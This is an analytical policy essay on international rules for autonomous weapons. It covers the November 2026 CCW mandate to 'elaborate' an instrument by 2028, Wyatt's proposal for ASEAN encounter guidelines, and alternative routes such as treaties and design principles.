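| Mandate adopted in November 2026 | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

### How the text changed overnight

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. A clear majority supported Schialer's draft early in the week, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening all the operative parts of the draft were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed.

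Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed overnight. On Friday afternoon it was for a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still included an instruction for the group to "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had gone.

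Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of this account rest on what delegates said in the corridors, including a report that Russia's chief delegate claimed to have no instructions from Moscow permitting any negotiations. But the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed the central point in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), saying that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "elaborate".

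The parties adopted the result early on Saturday 21 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the GGE must now write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, without prejudging the instrument's nature. The group will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. In its 2028 report, it must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

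Reactions to the mandate differed widely. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry release that called it "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it watered down, and the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement that year.

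The wording supports the critics more than the Swiss ministry. The 2021 mandate already said "elaborate, by consensus", so that phrase is not an advance. But in 2021 the group had to elaborate possible measures, and now it has to elaborate a complete instrument. It can start from the elements agreed in September, though it has fewer days than either of the pro-treaty proposals offered. Thöni expects the group to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. Russia removed the reference to prohibitions from the mandate and can refuse to include any in the instrument.

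The forecast in Wyatt's 2020 article has therefore held. There is no pre-emptive ban, and the GGE cannot produce one before 2028. By then, a ban may come too late to be pre-emptive. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. Wyatt's explanation for the deadlock has proved less accurate. He gave most weight to the lack of a definition and to dual-use technology, but in November the parties already had a working description of the weapons. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, and they prevailed because decisions require consensus.

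### Who leads the talks

Small and middle powers now do most of the diplomatic work. The seven sponsors of the fast timetable included no great power. Brazil spoke for the 42 states in 2025, a Peruvian drafted the mandate, and Dutch and Swiss diplomats chaired the expert group and the conference. Wyatt's complaint was about what scholars were studying in 2019, so this record doesn't refute it, but it does give scholars more reason to study smaller states. These states have set the agenda but could not decide the outcome, and they had to concede much in the final text.

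Their conduct fits his account of middle powers less well. He expected such states to want the weapons and prefer flexible rules, but most of those now active in Geneva want binding law. The United States is the strongest advocate of a voluntary document.

His own region is still not prominent among the leaders, and none of the seven sponsors is in Southeast Asia. The main exception is the Philippines, which has co-sponsored proposals for a binding protocol and hosted a meeting in Manila in December 2023 on the Indo-Pacific's views of autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement also submitted a paper to the Review Conference urging states to pursue a binding instrument, so ASEAN's members have again endorsed one collectively.

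Wyatt's first variable, the threats a state faces, may explain the division among smaller powers better than their size. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama have no hostile neighbour racing to build these weapons, while Japan has several armed rivals nearby. In 2024 Japan's government told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones. 日本時事新聞 defends this position by arguing that a protocol binds only the states that join it. If China, Russia and North Korea stayed out, Japan would be bound by limits that its neighbours had not accepted.

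A threat can also push a government toward arms control. Pakistan faces a larger and richer rival in India, and a state that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to want a treaty that prevents one. Pakistan told the conference that the decision on a mandate would make or break the convention's credibility.

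## What existing military agreements suggest about other routes

The mandate of November 2026 gives the Geneva talks until 2028 to produce an instrument that may not be binding. Wyatt had already stopped expecting quick results from Geneva and looked for rules elsewhere. He considered a dominant military power, a global institution such as the UN, and a regional organisation as possible sources. He chose the regional organisation, partly because Southeast Asian defence ministers had recently agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave during encounters.

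### A dominant power, the UN or a region

A dominant power can set rules for a weapon while other states depend on that power for supply. Wyatt thinks the United States was in that position with drones in the early 2000s but did not use the advantage. By the time Washington tried to set norms for drones, in 2015 and 2016, China and Israel had become the leading sellers. Wyatt thinks the attempt only partly succeeded and that it increased the influence of those two competitors. Governments that disliked American conditions could buy elsewhere. Indonesia, for example, got its armed drones from China.

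This case may show only that the United States acted too late. It acted earlier on military AI, issuing a political declaration on responsible use in February 2023. More than 50 states endorsed it, including many friendly governments, but China and Russia did not. Acting early did not bring in the main rivals, which supports Wyatt's doubts about this route.

Wyatt ruled out the UN in the near term because the CCW talks had stalled, but he thought a regional body could agree on something while those talks continued. ASEAN also works by consensus, so its members would still have a veto. However, Russia and the United States would not take part, and less would be at stake because the guidelines Wyatt had in mind are non-binding.

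### Choosing among four forums

Wyatt compared four forums that ASEAN leads. They differ mainly in which outside powers attend and whether defence officials do the work.

| Forum | Members | Wyatt's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia Summit | ASEAN states and eight others, including China, Russia and the United States | Least suitable. It relies on meetings between leaders and cannot organise practical defence cooperation. |
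| ASEAN Regional Forum | 27 members | Too broad for sensitive subjects, with a reputation as a "talk shop". |
| ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) | ASEAN states only | Best. It connects the armed forces that would use the weapons, without China or the United States. |
| ADMM-Plus | ASEAN states and the same eight others | Has useful working groups and joint exercises, but outside powers could interfere or cause delay. |

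Wyatt recommended a new expert working group on autonomous weapons within the ADMM, and cited its cybersecurity group as a precedent. But in the defence ministers' joint statement on AI, ASEAN (2025) lists that group under the ADMM-Plus, which also includes the outside powers. The precedent shows that ministers will set up a technical group for a new subject, but not that they will do so without China and the United States.

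Events in October 2026 support Wyatt's preference for the smaller forum. China sent only its embassy's defence attaché to the ADMM-Plus meeting in the Philippines. Angeles (2026) reports in *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* that Chinese state media called this the lowest-ranking representative Beijing had ever sent. Ariffin (2026) reports in *Philippines rejects China's claim that it imposed 'obstacles' to ASEAN defence meeting* that Beijing accused Manila of putting "obstacles" in the way of its participation. A working group that needed China's agreement could easily have stalled over the same quarrel. But rules made without China do not cover the Chinese ships that Southeast Asian navies meet in disputed waters.

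### The air and maritime guidelines

The ministers adopted guidelines for air encounters in 2018 and for maritime interaction in 2019. Both documents are short, at seven and six pages. Under the air guidelines, military pilots who meet over the high seas should identify themselves, keep a safe distance, and avoid simulated attacks and rude gestures. Under the maritime guidelines, a ship or aircraft that receives a query should identify itself and respond promptly. A crew that feels challenged should first give a warning and a chance to withdraw. In a crisis, any two ministers can use a direct line to each other.

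Wyatt highlighted three features of the guidelines. They are voluntary and create no new legal obligations. Their drafters took definitions and procedures from rules that navies and air forces already used, including the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the international regulations for preventing collisions. The guidelines apply only on or over the high seas, a concession to governments that guard their sovereignty closely. Wyatt found the lack of detail discouraging in places but thought a similar document on autonomous weapons would be a significant step. It would contain a shared definition, a common view of acceptable use, and agreed ways to respond to another state's uncrewed systems. Governments would not have to defend it in public or impose it on outsiders.

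Both documents already include uncrewed aircraft in their definitions, but their procedures assume that a person is present. The air guidelines make the aircraft's commander responsible for deciding whether another aircraft is a threat, and advise pilots to consider how others might misread their actions. In 2019 South Korean fighters fired more than 300 warning shots near a Russian military aircraft. Wyatt worried that an autonomous weapon in such an encounter might treat a warning as an attack. New guidelines would therefore need to specify which officer counts as the commander of an uncrewed aircraft and how the aircraft should react to a warning.

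Wyatt also proposed that ASEAN members share technology to make the rules more attractive. He thought access to technology or exchanges of personnel would appeal to Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia, but less to Singapore, which has a more advanced arms industry. That is a weakness, because the region's most likely supplier has the least to gain. Sharing would also speed up the spread of the weapons whose risks the guidelines are supposed to limit. Wyatt accepted that spread as unavoidable and hoped that joint training would build trust.

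He also suggested a more active version, an information and coordination centre modelled on Asia's agreement against piracy. But Indonesia and Malaysia, which border the busy Strait of Malacca, stayed out of that agreement when it took effect in 2006.

Wyatt and Galliott developed the idea in a 2021 book chapter, *Proposing a Regional Normative Framework*. They wanted states to establish common procedures and de-escalation channels before the demonstration point, when a new weapon first shows its full value. They expected autonomous systems to encourage brinkmanship and make it hard to tell who was responsible for an attack. Their timing makes sense for voluntary rules, since a state that has just gained an advantage has less reason to accept limits on it.

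### A seized patrol boat

Wyatt feared that a state might seize or destroy a neighbour's uncrewed vessel to send a message, assuming that the owner would react less strongly than to an attack on a crew. Past incidents partly support that assumption. In December 2016 a Chinese ship took a US Navy underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines, and China returned it within a week after American protests. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. The United States came close to attacking Iran in response, but President Trump called off the strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

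Suppose an ASEAN navy's uncrewed patrol boat is crossing the high seas when a neighbour's frigate approaches. The frigate's captain radios the boat and gets no answer. The captain cannot tell whether the boat is armed, whether anyone is watching through its cameras, or whether it has broken down. If the frigate's crew tows it away, they may believe they are salvaging lost equipment while the owner's government believes they have captured a warship.

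A shared definition would clarify the legal status of uncrewed boats. The maritime guidelines cover warships under the law of the sea's definition, which requires a commissioned commander and a crew. An uncrewed boat might instead count as a naval auxiliary, a category for other vessels in military service, but the guidelines leave this unclear. New wording could give uncrewed boats the same protection as crewed ships.

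Both sides would then follow set procedures. The boat could broadcast its identity and a way to contact its operators, who would have to answer within an agreed time. The captain would warn the boat and wait before acting. Under the existing guidelines, neither side may board or salvage the other's vessel after an incident without explicit consent. Ministers could use the direct line while the boat stayed where it was.

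None of this would stop a government that had decided to seize the boat. It could break a voluntary rule without legal penalty, though it could no longer plausibly call the seizure a misunderstanding. A definition also would not let the neighbour verify whether software or a person was controlling the boat at the time, a difficulty Wyatt recognised.

The limits on where the maritime guidelines apply are a larger problem. The guidelines follow the law of the sea in distinguishing the high seas from exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. Read literally, they do not apply in those zones, which take in most of the South China Sea. They would not have applied to the American drone that China seized in 2016 about 50 nautical miles from the Philippines, and neither navy belonged to an ASEAN state.

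The experience of the United States and the Soviet Union suggests that rules for encounters can still help. In 1972 the two governments agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. Dangerous incidents became less common. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Wyatt used Horowitz's theory in his thesis.

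The 1972 agreement was binding, however, and it did not settle disputes about where ships could go. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. ASEAN's guidelines have the same limit where ASEAN members disagree about who owns the water.

### What ASEAN has done since

The ADMM took up military AI in February 2025, when ministers adopted the joint statement in Penang. They recognised that their armed forces were already using AI, and that it could start an arms race, lead to miscalculation and lower the threshold for conflict. They committed to ensuring that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines". They also agreed to cooperate through training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms".

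This gives some support to Wyatt's choice of forum, since the ministers reached an agreement on the subject and endorsed safeguards for human control over the use of force. But the statement does not mention autonomous weapons by name, define any weapon or set out procedures for encounters. It encourages the existing ADMM-Plus working groups to include AI in their work rather than creating a new group. The ministers adopted the cooperation that Wyatt had proposed as an incentive, but not the rules it was meant to encourage them to accept.

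In August 2025 a network of ASEAN defence institutes (NADI), which advises governments unofficially, met in Thailand to discuss how to follow up the statement. The *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records that a researcher from Brunei's defence ministry said the statement lacked comprehensive governance and ethical safeguards. An Indonesian general proposed a permanent ADMM working group on AI and a code of responsible use, which is close to Wyatt's plan. Another Indonesian officer wanted a binding code, and Malaysia's defence institute favoured binding regional policies in the long term. These recommendations were not government positions, but they show that some people in the region's defence establishments want more than voluntary guidance.

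Nine ASEAN members attended, but Cambodia, which had fought a five-day border conflict with Thailand a month earlier, did not. The fighting was mainly on land, where guidelines for the high seas do not apply.

In the same month, Abdul Rahman (2025) suggested a more gradual approach in *AI in Defence*. Militaries could include AI in their existing exercises, then use the lessons to agree to give advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders and to set a regional minimum for human oversight. He pointed to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when both sides used loitering munitions and swarms. Because such weapons put no pilots at risk, he argued, they could make small strikes routine until one led to a larger confrontation. Advance notice would be particularly useful in the patrol boat case, because the frigate's captain would know the boat was coming and whom to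 call.

Abdul Rahman had earlier urged Malaysia, the chair in 2025, to work with its successor, the Philippines, to keep AI on the agenda, as Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025) reported. But when the ministers met in October 2026, they adopted two documents marking the anniversaries of ASEAN's friendship treaty and the ADMM. Angeles describes both as reaffirming general commitments. Singapore then took over the chair, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). It also held the chair when ministers adopted the air guidelines in 2018, so it has experience guiding a similar document to adoption. More than six years after Wyatt's proposal, ASEAN has agreed on principles for military AI but still has no procedures for autonomous weapons.

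The political scientist Ingvild Bode and colleagues raise a deeper objection to voluntary measures. They argue that without binding law, the way armed forces design and use weapons gradually establishes what counts as acceptable. If navies routinely let one operator supervise 20 armed boats, that arrangement may become the normal standard of human control even though no government voted for it. Guidelines that ministers base on existing practice could then make a weak standard look official. Wyatt could reply that practice will develop in any case, and that early guidelines at least give officers something to aim for. That reply works only if the guidelines set a higher standard than armed forces already meet.

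### Treaties outside the CCW and the military AI summits

States that want binding law can work outside the Geneva talks, which require consensus. They can negotiate among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, or use the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations or adopt a text. The Arms Trade Treaty was adopted through the Assembly in 2013. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final negotiating conference, supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China joined the treaty in 2020.

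The Assembly's committee vote in October 2026 suggests that a text on autonomous weapons could also win a large majority. But that vote was for negotiations under the CCW, and some governments that supported it might not support a separate process. A treaty cannot bind Russia or the United States unless they join, and members may leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to withdraw from the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia. A treaty outside the CCW would still bind its members and could put pressure on other states and manufacturers. But if a government's main rival stayed out, the treaty would protect that government less than an agreement about encounters would if the rival accepted it.

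The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain take a softer approach and cover all military uses of AI. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, where about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. Major powers may therefore reject even a voluntary document, which counts against Wyatt's idea that soft rules could build a consensus for stronger ones, although a small group of neighbouring states may have more practical reasons to agree.

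### Design principles in place of a ban

Another option is to regulate how armed forces design and buy weapons. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt (2022) proposed 11 ethical principles for military AI, adapted largely from codes for civilian technology. Under these principles, people must be able to explain a system's decisions, and those who build and use it must remain accountable for them. The system should meet safety certification standards, preferably international ones or otherwise criteria that allied militaries develop together. Its designers should prevent unjust bias and prepare for malfunctions. Other principles concern soldiers' welfare and environmental damage.

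The article also contains Wyatt's fullest case against a ban. He and his co-authors argue that a ban would delay weapons that could spare civilians by choosing targets more accurately. It would also stop researchers from collecting the data they need to judge whether autonomous systems can be trusted. They argue that the dispute over what to prohibit would hold up practical standards, including rules to prevent two states' weapons from escalating a chance encounter, and that a ban would push development into secret programmes and toward militias that care least about the law.

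These arguments are strongest against a complete ban on development and weaker against a two-tier treaty, which would leave many autonomous weapons legal. The article cites other scholars to support the predicted humanitarian benefit but reports no trials. Its claim that calls for a ban discouraged ethical standards is doubtful, because the CCW's parties adopted their guiding principles in 2019 and the Pentagon adopted its own in 2020, both while the Campaign was pressing for a ban. Secret programmes are a real danger, but voluntary principles would do no more than a treaty to expose them.

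Galliott and colleagues illustrate their approach with a "minimally just" weapon that can restrict or cancel an attack. If a commander ordered a strike and the weapon then detected surrendering soldiers or a Red Cross symbol, it would abort. This function is modest and useful because the machine can only prevent harm that a person has ordered. The weapon would still have to recognize these signs reliably, and an enemy could display the symbol unlawfully to protect a military target. The principles go further than this example, since they do not always require a person to supervise the moment of attack. People would control the weapon through its design, legal review and the decision to deploy it.

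Wyatt trusts the armed forces of democratic countries to test new weapons thoroughly. But in 2007, an automated anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. Wyatt cites the accident to argue that designers should plan for failure, but it also shows why outside checks matter even in a democracy.

Galliott and colleagues acknowledge that their principles may be vague, conflict with one another and be hard to enforce. To strengthen enforcement, they propose a group of independent experts with access to classified programmes. They cite the public reaction to the collapse of Google's AI ethics board as evidence that such groups can influence powerful organisations. But they also report that the board lasted barely a week and that Google did not replace it, so the episode is better evidence for the influence of bad publicity than for that of expert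 oversight.

They expect close allies such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) to adopt the principles first. These states already train together and could agree on how to test and certify their weapons. This might make an Australian patrol boat safer, but an Indonesian captain who met it at sea would still need to know how it would respond to a warning.
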